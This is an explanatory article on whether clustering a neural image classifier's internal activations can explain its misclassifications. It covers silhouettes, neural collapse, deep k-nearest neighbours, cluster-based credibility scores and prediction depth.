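# Explaining image classifiers' mistakes by clustering their internal representations

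## What clusters of activations are, and what it would mean to explain an error with them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "purse". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers used in those steps on many labelled pictures. ImageNet, a collection that researchers often use for training, has 1,000 classes and about 1,300 training pictures for each.

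Even a good network misclassifies some pictures, and its overall error rate doesn't show which kinds or why. One line of research looks for the answer in the pattern of numbers that each picture produces inside the network. Researchers group pictures with similar patterns, find the group that a misclassified picture falls into, and offer that group as the reason for the mistake. How well this explains the mistake depends on how researchers formed the groups and on what counts as an explanation.

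### From a picture to a confidence

A digital picture is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The network passes this list through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of many units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the output of the layer before. If x is the picture and f₁, f₂ and so on are the layers' calculations, then the layers' activations are h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), and so on up to the class scores.

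Each h is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and the vector that a picture produces at one layer is its representation at that layer. A vector of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a widely used network, produces a vector of 2,048 numbers, which marks a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. In either case, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

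That last hidden layer is called the penultimate layer. From its vector h, the network computes a score for each class c as a weighted sum, z_c = w_c · h + u_c. Training sets the weights w_c and the constant u_c. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a score of 3 for cat and 1 for dog, and no other classes, cat gets a probability of 0.88. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

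Two pictures can lie close together at one layer and far apart at another. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (2020) reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The lower layers tended to group pictures of similar colour and shape, while the higher layers grouped pictures of the same output class, whether or not they looked alike. Any claim that two pictures are "similar to the network" therefore needs to specify the layer.

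### Forming the clusters

A cluster is a group of pictures whose representations are closer to one another than to those of other pictures, according to a specified distance measure and algorithm. Three families of algorithm are common.

In k-means, the analyst chooses a number of clusters, k. The program starts with k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The final averages are the clusters' centroids. Different starting centres can lead to different results, so analysts usually run the program several times and keep the tightest grouping. The method works best when the true groups are round and of similar size.

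Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each picture as its own cluster. The program then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between clusters, which can be the distance between their nearest members, between their farthest members, or the average over all pairs. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at a chosen height gives a set of clusters.

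Density-based clustering looks for crowded regions. *A density-based algorithm for discovering clusters in large spatial databases with noise* (1996) introduced DBSCAN, the best-known algorithm of this kind. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours inside the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with the other points around them. Clusters can have any shape, and points in sparse regions belong to no cluster. Leaving some points unclustered is useful for studying errors, because a misclassified picture may simply be unlike any of the others.

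Clustering algorithms that take the number of clusters, k, as a setting "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like" (Rousseeuw, 1987, *Silhouettes*). Their output is therefore not evidence that the data contain clusters, and choosing k is a separate problem.

Analysts often apply dimensionality reduction before clustering or plotting. It replaces each long vector with a short one while trying to keep the overall arrangement. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the few directions along which the vectors vary most. According to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), the usual purpose is to make global structure and the separation of classes visible, though a two-dimensional plot can also mislead.

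### Measuring the clusters

Cohesion is how close the members of a group lie to one another, and separation is how far the group lies from the others. Rousseeuw's silhouette combines the two in one score for each picture:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the picture's mean distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the picture is well inside its group, a score near 0 means it is between two groups, and a score near −1 means it is much closer to the other group than to its own.

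In a two-dimensional example where centroids stand in for whole groups, the cats are at (−2, 0), the dogs are at (2, 0), and a picture labelled "cat" is at (1, 0). Its distance to the cats is a = 3 and its distance to the dogs is b = 1, so s = (1 − 3) / 3 = −0.67. The picture belongs with the dogs by position.

The silhouette s is negative here only because the groups are the class labels. Rousseeuw pointed out that silhouettes depend on the grouping and not on the algorithm that produced it, so they can be computed for class labels as well as for clusters. If k-means had formed the groups with these centroids, it would have put the picture with the dogs, and s would be +0.67. *Medoid Silhouette clustering with automatic cluster number selection* (2023) gives the general rule that a silhouette computed from the centres cannot be negative when every point is assigned to its nearest centre.

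Using centroids in place of the individual points can also change the score. Suppose the other cats are two pictures at (−2, 3) and (−2, −3), and the dogs are two pictures at (2, 3) and (2, −3). The centroids have not moved, but the mean distances are now 4.24 and 3.16, and s rises to −0.25. *Scalable and Distributed Silhouette Approximation* (2026) reports that the gap between the full and the simplified score can be arbitrarily large. The average silhouette over a whole data set can also be misleading. In Rousseeuw's example of seven identical points and one distant outlier, it is 0.88 even though the only "structure" is the outlier.

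Rousseeuw called a point with a silhouette near −1 almost certainly "misclassified", meaning that it was in the wrong group. A network's mistake is a wrong answer, and a low silhouette doesn't imply one. The network in the example gets the cat at (1, 0) wrong if it answers "dog" for every point to the right of 0, but gets it right if its boundary is at 1.5. The cat's silhouette is −0.67 in both cases.

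Purity is the share of a cluster's members that belong to its most common class, so a cluster of 80 dogs and 20 cats has a purity of 0.8 whatever the network answers. Explaining errors therefore also requires measures that take those answers into account. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) defines two. The cluster error rate is the share of the cluster's pictures that the network misclassifies, and the error coverage is the share of all the network's errors that fall in the cluster. A cluster of three misclassified pictures has an error rate of 100% but covers almost none of the errors, while a cluster containing the whole data set covers all of them but only gives the network's overall error rate.

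Singla and colleagues' analysis of ImageNet's purses illustrates both measures, a group's error rate and its share of the errors. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.85% of the pictures labelled "purse". The researchers ran the same pictures through a second network, chosen because its activations are easier to visualise, and used a decision tree to find an activation in its penultimate layer that was associated with failure. This activation appeared to respond to buckles. Where it was low, the error rate rose to 41.79%, and this group contained 64.09% of the errors. These figures imply that the group contains about 47% of the purses and that the error rate among the rest is about 21%. The group is defined by a threshold on one activation rather than by closeness, but both measures work for any group.

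The last measure, AUROC, applies to any score meant to flag errors. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. A random score gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect score gets 1. If we score each purse yes or no by whether it belongs to the buckle-less group, and count ties as half, the AUROC is about 0.62.

### Four things that "the cluster explains the error" can mean

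Someone who finds the group of purses without buckles and announces that it explains the network's errors might be making any of four claims:

1. Prediction: the network is more likely to misclassify a purse in this group than a purse outside it.
2. Description: the misclassified purses have something in common that a person can recognise, namely the missing buckle.
3. Similarity: the network itself treats these purses as alike.
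4. Cause: the network got these purses wrong because the buckle was missing.

To show that a group predicts errors, its error rate must be above the base rate on new pictures that were not used to form or select the group. The purse figures do not meet this standard, because they come from the same pictures that the decision tree searched for failures; Singla and colleagues say that they want to guide engineers, not predict failure. A usable predictor must also work without the true label, which nobody has when the network is in use. This rules out the silhouette of −0.67, which is computed using the label "cat", and any group of pictures whose true label is "purse". Another group from Singla and colleagues does not require the true label. Among the pictures that the network called a Rhodesian Ridgeback, a breed of dog, 20.93% were something else, and the figure rose to 31.84% where an activation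 that seems to respond to dog collars was low. But the network already gives a confidence with every answer, so a cluster is useful as a predictor only if it improves on what that confidence predicts alone.

To describe the errors, a trait has to be more common among the failures than among correctly classified pictures of the same class, preferably as judged by people who do not know which pictures failed. That nine in ten misclassified purses lie on a table means little if nine in ten correctly classified purses do too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) automates the naming of traits. Its method embeds the test pictures with a separate vision-language model, subtracts the average embedding of each class so that the surroundings count for more than the main object, reduces the dimensions and clusters the results. It then shows a collage of each cluster to a generative model, which describes it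 in five words. This description of the cluster also describes the errors only if it fits the failures better than the successes. People find the naming hard as well. In a study by Singla and colleagues, four of 14 machine-learning practitioners could not describe one of the two groupings they saw, in some cases because the feature mixed two things, such as sky and wires.

Sometimes the odd pictures share a wrong label. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) describes two clusters of activations within ImageNet's class "tiger cat", one made up of tigers. A network that classifies those pictures as "tiger" is correct, so there is no mistake to explain.

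Claims about similarity require the vectors to be activations of the network under study, at a stated layer. *Beyond Benchmarks* clusters another model's embeddings, and the buckle activation also comes from a different network from the one that made the errors. Singla and colleagues accept that, as a result, such features are attributes of the data and not necessarily part of what the inspected network uses.

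Even with the right vectors, distances between them may reflect differences that later layers ignore. One can test for this by replacing each vector with the centroid of its cluster and running the rest of the network. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small language models they had trained to match brackets. The simplified network behaved much like the original on sequences with familiar structure, but less so on unfamiliar structures and deeper nesting. The same could easily happen with images, so clusters that capture what a network treats as similar on its usual data may not do so on a new kind of photograph.

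Causal claims need the strongest evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On the lowest rung, one observes that A and B go together. On the middle rung, one changes A and sees whether B changes. The top rung concerns a single case: "For this input, would changing A have changed B?" Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. For example, purses without buckles may also tend to be soft cloth bags, and the cloth, rather than the missing buckle, may cause the errors. More pictures of the same sort would not show which is responsible. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that for almost all causal models, observation alone cannot determine the effects of interventions.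 The network also correctly classified 58% of the purses in the group, so a missing buckle cannot fully explain any one error.

To establish the cause, someone has to add a buckle to the picture, or alter the activation, and see whether the answer changes. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) altered activations in an ImageNet network with a sparse final layer, which uses few features. Setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer for over 30% of the misclassified pictures. This is evidence about individual errors, which a cluster's error rate cannot provide. It doesn't show whether some other change would also have corrected the answer, or what in the picture activated the feature.

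The cause of an error may not lie in the particular network. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin images that every model in the study misclassified. If errors were scattered at random, there would have been between 0 and 3. Ambiguous images or shared training data could explain the difference, and in either case it would be odd to blame the internal geometry of one network.

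Researchers often describe their findings as causes when they have only grouped activations and inspected the corresponding pictures. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis* (2018), an early paper on this approach, sorted activations into clusters and concluded that the pictures in them "make misclassifications for different reasons". *Cluster Paths* (2025) claims to give evidence of "the root causes of misclassifications" from displays of pictures that share a route through the network. The habit extends well beyond research on image classifiers. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attributed this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable results. Singla and colleagues were more careful, and labeled both the buckle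 and the dog collar "correlated, not causal".

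## Misclassified images that lie in another class's cluster

In the simplest analysis of this kind, researchers cluster pictures by their representations at a single layer. If a cat that the network called a dog lies in a cluster of dogs, they conclude that the network made the mistake because it represents this cat much as it represents dogs. In *Unsupervised clustering based understanding of CNN*, Girish, Singh and Ralescu (2019) used clustering to try to make convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, easier to interpret, since people working in medical diagnosis or autonomous driving are sceptical of results that nobody can explain.

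In the last layers, a misclassified cat image that lies in the dog cluster may not be independent evidence about the mistake. Algorithms such as k-means use neither the labels nor the network's answers, but the network computes its answer from the same numbers that the analyst clusters. Under certain conditions, a misclassified image must lie closest to the class that the network chose.

### Why the observation can be circular

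Let μ_c be the average representation of class c, and write ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v. The squared distance from a picture's representation h to the class mean expands to

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 μ_c · h + ‖μ_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if all the class means have equal length. In that case, only the middle term differs between classes, so the nearest mean belongs to the class with the largest μ_c · h.

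The network's score for class c is z_c = w_c · h + u_c. Suppose that the constants u_c are equal and that each weight vector w_c is the class mean μ_c multiplied by the same positive number. The class with the largest μ_c · h then has the highest score, so the network always predicts the class with the nearest mean.

In the earlier example, the cats' mean is (−2, 0), the dogs' mean is (2, 0) and the picture labelled "cat" is at (1, 0). With weights equal to the means and constants of zero, the cat score is −2 and the dog score is 2, so the network classifies the picture as "dog". The dogs' mean is also nearer, at a squared distance of 1 compared with 9 for the cats' mean. With these weights and constants, the network chooses the class with the nearer mean wherever the picture lies, except for ties. Changing the constants can alter this. If we add 6 to the cat score, it becomes 4 and the boundary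 moves to 1.5 on the first axis. The network then correctly classifies the picture as "cat", although the picture is still nearer the dogs' mean.

When the conditions hold, every image the network misclassifies lies nearest another class's mean, whether it shows a blurred cat, a cat on a dog's bed or a dog accidentally labelled "cat". Lying nearest another class's mean therefore cannot explain why a particular image was misclassified. The argument applies approximately to the centroids that k-means finds if each cluster consists almost entirely of one class and contains most of that class, because each centroid is then close to a class mean. Otherwise the centroids may differ from the class means, especially if the analyst asks for more or fewer clusters than there are classes.

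### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can push a network towards these conditions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks from three families on seven collections of pictures, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They continued training long after the networks classified almost every training picture correctly, and found four tendencies in the penultimate layer, which they called neural collapse:

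1. The representations of each class's training pictures shrink towards the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the average of all the means, approach equal lengths and equal angles, and spread as far apart as those constraints allow. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1). Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart.
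3. The weight vectors w_c become proportional to these centred means.
4. The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest training mean.

By the expansion above, the fourth tendency follows from the second and third if the constants u_c compensate for measuring the means from their average instead of from zero. Papyan and colleagues also proved that, in two standard mathematical settings for training the final layer, the first two tendencies imply the other two.

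Few training errors remain to explain by this stage, so the agreement needs to be tested on new pictures. Papyan and colleagues measured how often the network's answer for a test picture differed from the class with the nearest training mean, and found that this rate tended towards zero as training continued. In such a network, finding a misclassified test picture nearest the mean of the wrong class adds almost nothing to knowing the network's answer.

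The test pictures don't collapse, however. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) divided the average squared distance of pictures from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. This ratio is zero when collapse is complete. Across five collections of small pictures, it often but not always fell close to zero on training pictures, and it remained much higher on test pictures in every setting. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they also replaced the class means with the centroids that k-means found in the test representations. This reduced the ratio, but the test pictures still did not collapse.

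This spread doesn't remove the circularity by itself, because the expansion holds for any h, however far from its class, but it does make the agreement less exact. Real weights and means line up only approximately, so near each boundary there is a region where the class with the nearest mean is not the class with the highest score. Scattered test pictures are more likely to fall there than training pictures packed tightly around their means. Computing centroids from the test pictures, or taking them from k-means, adds a further discrepancy.

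Networks collapse to different degrees. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the signs appear before a network fits its training data perfectly and strengthen gradually afterwards. Mathematicians have since worked out conditions under which collapse must happen or is the best solution available to training. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2025 proof for wide networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a later proof for deep regularised ResNets and transformers. However, *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* states that inspecting the feature layers of trained networks does not support the collapse hypothesis. Hui and colleagues add that networks trained for less than one full pass through their data, as is common with very large internet datasets, never fit that data closely enough to collapse. Anyone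 who clusters a penultimate layer can check for collapse directly by counting how often the network's answer differs from the class with the nearest mean.

A complete collapse would also remove most of the information an explanation needs, because class means that are all equally far apart give no reason why the network confuses cats with dogs more often than with trucks. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) relies on real networks falling short of this symmetry. It treats each weight vector w_c as a template for its class and compares the most similar pairs of templates with the pairs of classes that the network most often confuses. The paper reports a closer match in networks whose similar classes also share a specific category in WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. The templates come from the weights alone, so a match with the errors on test pictures is not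 circular. However, the comparison is between pairs of classes, so it doesn't explain why the network confused one particular cat with a dog and not another.

Differences within a class disappear too. Hui and colleagues describe a network that learns to sort ten kinds of picture into two groups of five. If every picture collapsed onto one of two points, no classifier using those points could identify the original ten kinds with more than 20% accuracy. Clustering such a layer would recover only the network's two groups. In a small preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, they found that the first two hidden layers of a network collapsed later and less than the third and last, which is one reason to look for explanations in earlier layers.

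### Silhouettes and class maps

The same circularity can enter through the score instead of the cluster. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2022), in *Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers*, adapted the silhouette from clusters to classifiers. Their version uses no distances. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the picture's label, and q the highest probability that it gives to any other class. They define the probability of the alternative class, or PAC, and from it the silhouette s:

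PAC = q / (p + q)

s = 1 − 2 PAC = (p − q) / (p + q)

The silhouette is negative exactly when q is larger than p, which is exactly when the network's answer differs from the label, so misclassified pictures have negative silhouettes by definition. The cat at (1, 0), with scores of −2 and 2, has a silhouette of −0.96. Adding 6 to the cat score, as before, raises the silhouette to +0.76, although the picture hasn't moved and its distance-based silhouette is still −0.67.

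A negative silhouette of this kind cannot explain an error, but its size shows how strongly the network preferred the wrong class. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw computed these silhouettes for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, using a 56-layer ResNet with 94% accuracy. The average silhouette was 0.87 overall and 0.95 for automobiles, but below 0.8 for cats and for dogs. Many misclassified pictures had silhouettes close to −1, so the network was often confidently wrong. They also plotted the PAC against properties measured from the pictures and found that the PAC tended to be lower for brighter pictures. Such a relation is informative because the PAC's definition does not involve brightness.

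A second measure, farness, is more useful for separating kinds of error. For each class, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw average the score vectors (the ten class scores before softmax) of its training pictures. They then measure how far a test picture's score vector lies from that average, giving less weight to directions in which the class varies more. The picture's farness from the class is the estimated probability that a random member of the class lies no farther out, so a farness of 0.99 puts the picture at the outer edge of the class. A picture is an outlier if its farness from every class exceeds a cutoff, 0.99 by default.

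Combined with the PAC, this measure distinguishes a cat with dog-like scores from a cat whose scores resemble those of no class. A class map shows both numbers for every picture with a given label. On the map for airplanes, several of the airplanes that the network classified as ships had water in the picture. Three of these were seaplanes, and two of the seaplanes were outliers. The network also classified a cat in a blue container as a ship and a cat in a picture with prominent straight lines as a truck, and both were outliers. Some correctly classified pictures were outliers too, including an airplane photographed from an unusual angle above a city.

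The picture with the highest PAC on the cat class map also had a very high farness. It was a frog mislabelled "cat". The class map made the picture easy to find, but a person had to look at it to see that the label was wrong.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw noticed that pictures with a higher PAC tended to be farther from their labelled class, and took this to suggest that unusual pictures caused more of the errors than wrong labels did. This is weak evidence, because both numbers come from the same ten scores. A picture labelled "cat" whose scores favour "dog" will usually have untypical scores for a cat, whether the picture is unusual or mislabelled. The mislabelled frog showed this same pattern. The water behind the seaplanes is a plausible reason for the answer "ship", but nobody removed it to see whether the answer changed.

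### Where the cluster disagrees with the answer or the label

In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They clustered its softmax outputs, which give ten probabilities for each picture, rather than its hidden-layer representations. For each digit, they averaged the outputs for the correctly classified training pictures, and they used the ten averages as the starting centres for k-means.

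Two images of a 6 fell in the wrong clusters, one nearer the centroid for 5 and the other nearer the centroid for 8. The network still classified both as 6, as the paper's text and probability plot show, although a caption calls them misclassified. For each image, the network gave a high probability to both 6 and the digit with the nearer centroid, with 6 slightly ahead.

The expansion shows why this can happen only near a tie. If each centroid had probability 1 for its own digit and 0 for the rest, all the centroids would have length 1, so the nearest would always belong to the digit with the highest probability. Real centroids have a probability slightly below 1 for their own digit because they average over some pictures the network is unsure about. Suppose two classes have centroids at (0.98, 0.02) and (0.04, 0.96). A picture with probabilities (0.505, 0.495) would be assigned to the first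 class but lie nearer the second centroid.

Sikar and colleagues suggest instead that the two pictures were reassigned because k-means had moved the centroids for 5, 6 and 8 farther than the others. Those centroids moved only 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the movements look more like a result of the two reassignments than their cause. A picture split evenly between two digits lies about 0.7 from either centroid, so adding one to a cluster of about 6,000 moves the average by 0.7 / 6,000, or about 0.0001. The other seven centroids didn't move, apart from rounding error. The network classified about 59,000 training pictures correctly (98.38%), and the cluster matched the network's answer for all but these two.

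The tigers that *ChannelExplorer* found under the label "tiger cat" are a more useful exception, because the clusters separate images that share a label. The study recorded how strongly 50 pictures with this label activated each channel of InceptionV3, an ImageNet network. (A channel is a grid of units that detect the same feature in different parts of the picture.) The tigers were consistently separate from the cats in the last few blocks of layers, where some channels were active for one group and inactive for the other.

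*ChannelExplorer* doesn't report what the network predicted for these tigers. If the network predicted "tiger", the usual error count would include them all, and the cluster would correctly direct attention to the labels. If it predicted "tiger cat", they would be counted as correct, and only the clusters would reveal a problem. The grouping doesn't show which prediction the network made, because the analysts only compared pictures with the same label to one another.

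A class can split into two groups even when its labels are acceptable. For example, the same tool split ImageNet's class "ox" into musk oxen and bulls, and "bison" into animals in cold and in hot surroundings. Someone had to look at the pictures to tell these cases from the mislabelled tigers.

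## Comparing one image with its neighbours at every layer

Near a network's output, an image's position among the clusters mostly reflects the network's answer, especially after neural collapse. Earlier layers are less tied to that answer, so a misclassified cat may lie among other cats at one layer and among dogs at the next. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses such disagreements to score how well the training images support an answer.

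### Deep k-nearest neighbours

The method leaves the trained network as it is. Papernot and McDaniel run every training picture through the network and store its representation at each layer. For a new picture, the program then takes four steps:

1. At each layer, it finds the k training pictures with the most similar representations. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75 and measured similarity by the angle between the vectors.
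2. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours at all layers that have a different label.
3. It compares this count with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of several hundred labelled pictures kept out of training. The count for a calibration picture is the number of its neighbours that disagree with its true label. The candidate label's p-value is the share of calibration pictures whose count is at least as high.
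4. It answers with the label that has the highest p-value, and that p-value is the answer's credibility.

In symbols, for a picture x and a candidate label j:

α(x, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

p_j(x) = (number of calibration counts ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration pictures)

In an invented example, a network with three layers is given a picture of a cat. At the first, second and third layers, 10, 45 and 65 of the picture's 75 neighbours are not cats, so the count for "cat" is 120. If 30 of 750 calibration pictures have a count of 120 or more, the p-value for "cat" is 30/750, or 0.04. If all the neighbours that aren't cats are dogs, the count for "dog" is 65 + 30 + 10 = 105. If 36 calibration pictures have a count of 105 or more, the p-value for "dog" is 0.048. The method outputs "dog", but with a credibility of only 0.048, because the neighbours are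 mostly cats at the first layer and mostly dogs at the other two.

A p-value of 0.04 for "cat" means that 4% of the calibration pictures fit their own true labels at least as badly as this picture fits "cat", not that the picture has a 4% chance of being a cat. Among ordinary pictures, the p-values of the true labels are therefore spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, apart from ties, which push them up. A credibility of 0.5 is normal for an ordinary picture and is not a sign of doubt.

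Finding the layer at which the cat's neighbours changed also requires the separate counts, because the method adds them together to calculate credibility. Disagreements of 65, 45 and 10 would give the same total of 120 as 10, 45 and 65.

### What the neighbours showed about individual errors

Taking a vote over all layers made almost no difference on ordinary test pictures. In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, the error rate went from 0.8% to 0.9% on MNIST, from 9.4% to 9.1% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 6.6% to 6.4% on a collection of traffic signs. If the early layers often contained a right answer that the later layers lost, the vote should have corrected many mistakes. It may have done so, because these are net changes and the vote could also have made some right answers wrong.

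The vote helped much more with pictures altered slightly to fool the network. After one attack on SVHN, the network classified 4.7% of the pictures correctly, while the neighbours' vote classified 80.5% correctly. The early layers still placed many of these pictures near their original class. After a different attack, the vote was correct for only 17.9%, so even errors caused by deliberate attacks don't all develop in the same way.

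Papernot and McDaniel also searched the test sets for pictures where the method gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. They found pictures with wrong labels in MNIST and SVHN, such as a 4 labelled "9", and ambiguous ones, such as a house number cropped so that parts of two digits were visible. The neighbours helped to show that the label was at fault rather than the network. The search found no wrong labels among the traffic signs.

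The paper's most detailed case is a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet network classified as "basketball". Other researchers had linked the mistake to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training pictures in the last hidden layer and found seven black and three white basketball players, with a ball in the air that was similar in colour to the football. They suspected that the ball had contributed to the mistake, so they cropped it out. The network then classified the picture as "racket", and the nearest neighbours were now white tennis players against green backgrounds.

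The neighbours alone are weak evidence here, because the search covered only training pictures of the class the network had predicted, so it would have returned basketball pictures whatever the cause of the mistake. The crop is better evidence because it changed the network's prediction, although it removed the ball's surroundings as well as the ball. The search used a single layer, so it couldn't show where in the network the mistake arose.

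*Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (Stano, Benesova and Marták, 2020) proposed a similar aid for doctors. The method fits two bell curves to each unit's usual activations for a class and records which curves match a new scan's activations. It then retrieves the labelled scans with the most similar records. A doctor can compare the cases, but has to work out which shared trait mattered.

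### Clusters instead of neighbours

Searching tens of thousands of stored pictures at every layer is slow. *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference* (Lehmann and Ebner, 2022) replaces the search with clusters computed in advance. Lehmann and Ebner's first version, from 2021, gave only a yes-or-no warning, and they describe its detection rate as not yet sufficient. The 2022 version gives a credibility between 0 and 1.

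At each layer, Lehmann and Ebner reduce each training image's representation to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbours together. They cluster the resulting points with k-means, choosing the number of clusters that gives the best silhouette score. For each cluster, they list the classes whose share of the cluster is above a threshold t.

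A new picture falls into one cluster at each layer, and the program keeps only the classes listed for the picture's cluster at every layer. If no class is left, the credibility is 0. Otherwise, for each remaining class, the program looks up the share of that class's calibration pictures that fell into the same cluster at each layer. It then averages these shares over the layers, giving more weight to layers whose clusters have a clear majority class. The highest average is the picture's credibility.

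Suppose that an image of a cat falls into a cluster of cats, dogs and horses at the first layer, one of cats and dogs at the second, and one of dogs at the third. "Dog" is the only class in all three clusters. If the clusters contain 30%, 50% and 90% of the calibration dogs, and the layers have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the credibility is 0.72. The network's answer, "dog", is wrong, but the credibility is too high to reveal the mistake.

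Lehmann and Ebner tested the method on ordinary test pictures and on pictures from a different dataset. They gave Japanese characters to the MNIST network, CIFAR-10 photographs to the SVHN network and house numbers to the CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the average credibility and the time needed to score the ordinary pictures.

| Network trained on | Method | Ordinary pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Seconds |
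|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neighbours | 0.799 | 0.081 | 304.4 |
| MNIST | Clusters, t = 0.05 | 0.882 | 0.124 | 24.4 |
| MNIST | Clusters, t = 0.1 | 0.880 | 0.124 | 23.3 |
| SVHN | Neighbours | 0.501 | 0.146 | 1,137.7 |
| SVHN | Clusters, t = 0.05 | 0.635 | 0.233 | 83.4 |
| SVHN | Clusters, t = 0.1 | 0.451 | 0.145 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neighbours | 0.526 | 0.221 | 680.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clusters, t = 0.05 | 0.749 | 0.452 | 143.0 |
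| CIFAR-10 | Clusters, t = 0.1 | 0.353 | 0.150 | 152.5 |

Clustering was roughly 4 to 15 times faster. On MNIST, the choice between the two thresholds made almost no difference. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the higher threshold lowered the scores of unfamiliar pictures but also those of ordinary ones, probably because shorter lists are less likely to have a class in common. An AUROC would show which method detects unfamiliar pictures better, but averages can't, because they don't show how much the two groups' scores overlap.

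Detecting unfamiliar pictures is also a different task from explaining ordinary errors. A network trained on digits has no correct label for a Japanese character, so the best it can do is raise a warning. A misclassified cat has a correct label but may closely resemble the training pictures of dogs. Papernot and McDaniel's results are strongest on detecting unfamiliar pictures. Letters shown to a digit network got an average credibility of 6%, compared with an average softmax confidence of 33%, though the two scales are not directly comparable. In Lehmann and Ebner's test sets, about 10% of the ordinary SVHN pictures and 7.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures were misclassified. Their averages combine these errors with the correct answers, so we can't tell whether the errors scored lower.

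### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, looked for the layer at which the network's answer settles. They let a picture's 30 nearest training pictures vote on its class at a series of layers, from the raw pixels to the final softmax. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final answer. If the votes are cat, dog, dog and the network answers "dog", the depth is the second layer. If they are dog, cat, dog, it is the third, because the vote at the second layer was still "cat".

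The definition uses the network's answer rather than the true label, so it also applies to mistakes. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of each of three kinds of network on each of four collections of small pictures, leaving out a different random tenth of the training pictures each time. For the pictures left out, answers that settled in earlier layers were more likely to be correct on average, and were more consistent between copies of the network.

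When most copies misclassified a picture and their answers settled early, they tended to make the same mistake, so consistent answers can still be wrong. Some of what depth reveals about accuracy is also available from the network's class scores, without looking inside the network, so depth may add little. For one network on CIFAR-10, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between the two highest class scores, measured on a logarithmic scale.

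The paper's most useful result for explaining errors comes from comparing a picture's depth when it is left out of training with its depth when it is included. This gives three kinds of difficult picture, which Baldock and colleagues illustrate with birds:

- Some pictures look like a different class. Their answers settle early when they are left out and late when they are included. Birds in flight against a blue background are an example, because the network takes them for airplanes.
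- Others are ambiguous unless the network has been given the label. Their answers settle late when they are left out and early when they are included. Ostriches are an example.
- The rest are ambiguous either way, and their answers settle late in both cases. These include unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird.

A picture's nearest neighbours can belong to the wrong class even when the comparison uses raw pixels. If a picture looks like a different class, as the birds in flight do, the wrong class gets the most votes from the early layers onwards, and there may be no layer that moves the picture out of the right class. This is a problem for one of Papernot and McDaniel's arguments. They reasoned that a misclassified picture starts out in the right class, so some layer must have moved it to the wrong one.

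The ostriches support the argument better. In pictures like these, the early votes tend to favour the right class and the later ones the wrong class. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that best fitted this description and compared the network's answers with the vote at layer 4. The network was right for 25% of them, while the vote was right for 98%. In these cases, the middle of the network contained enough information for the right answer, but the final answer didn't reflect it.

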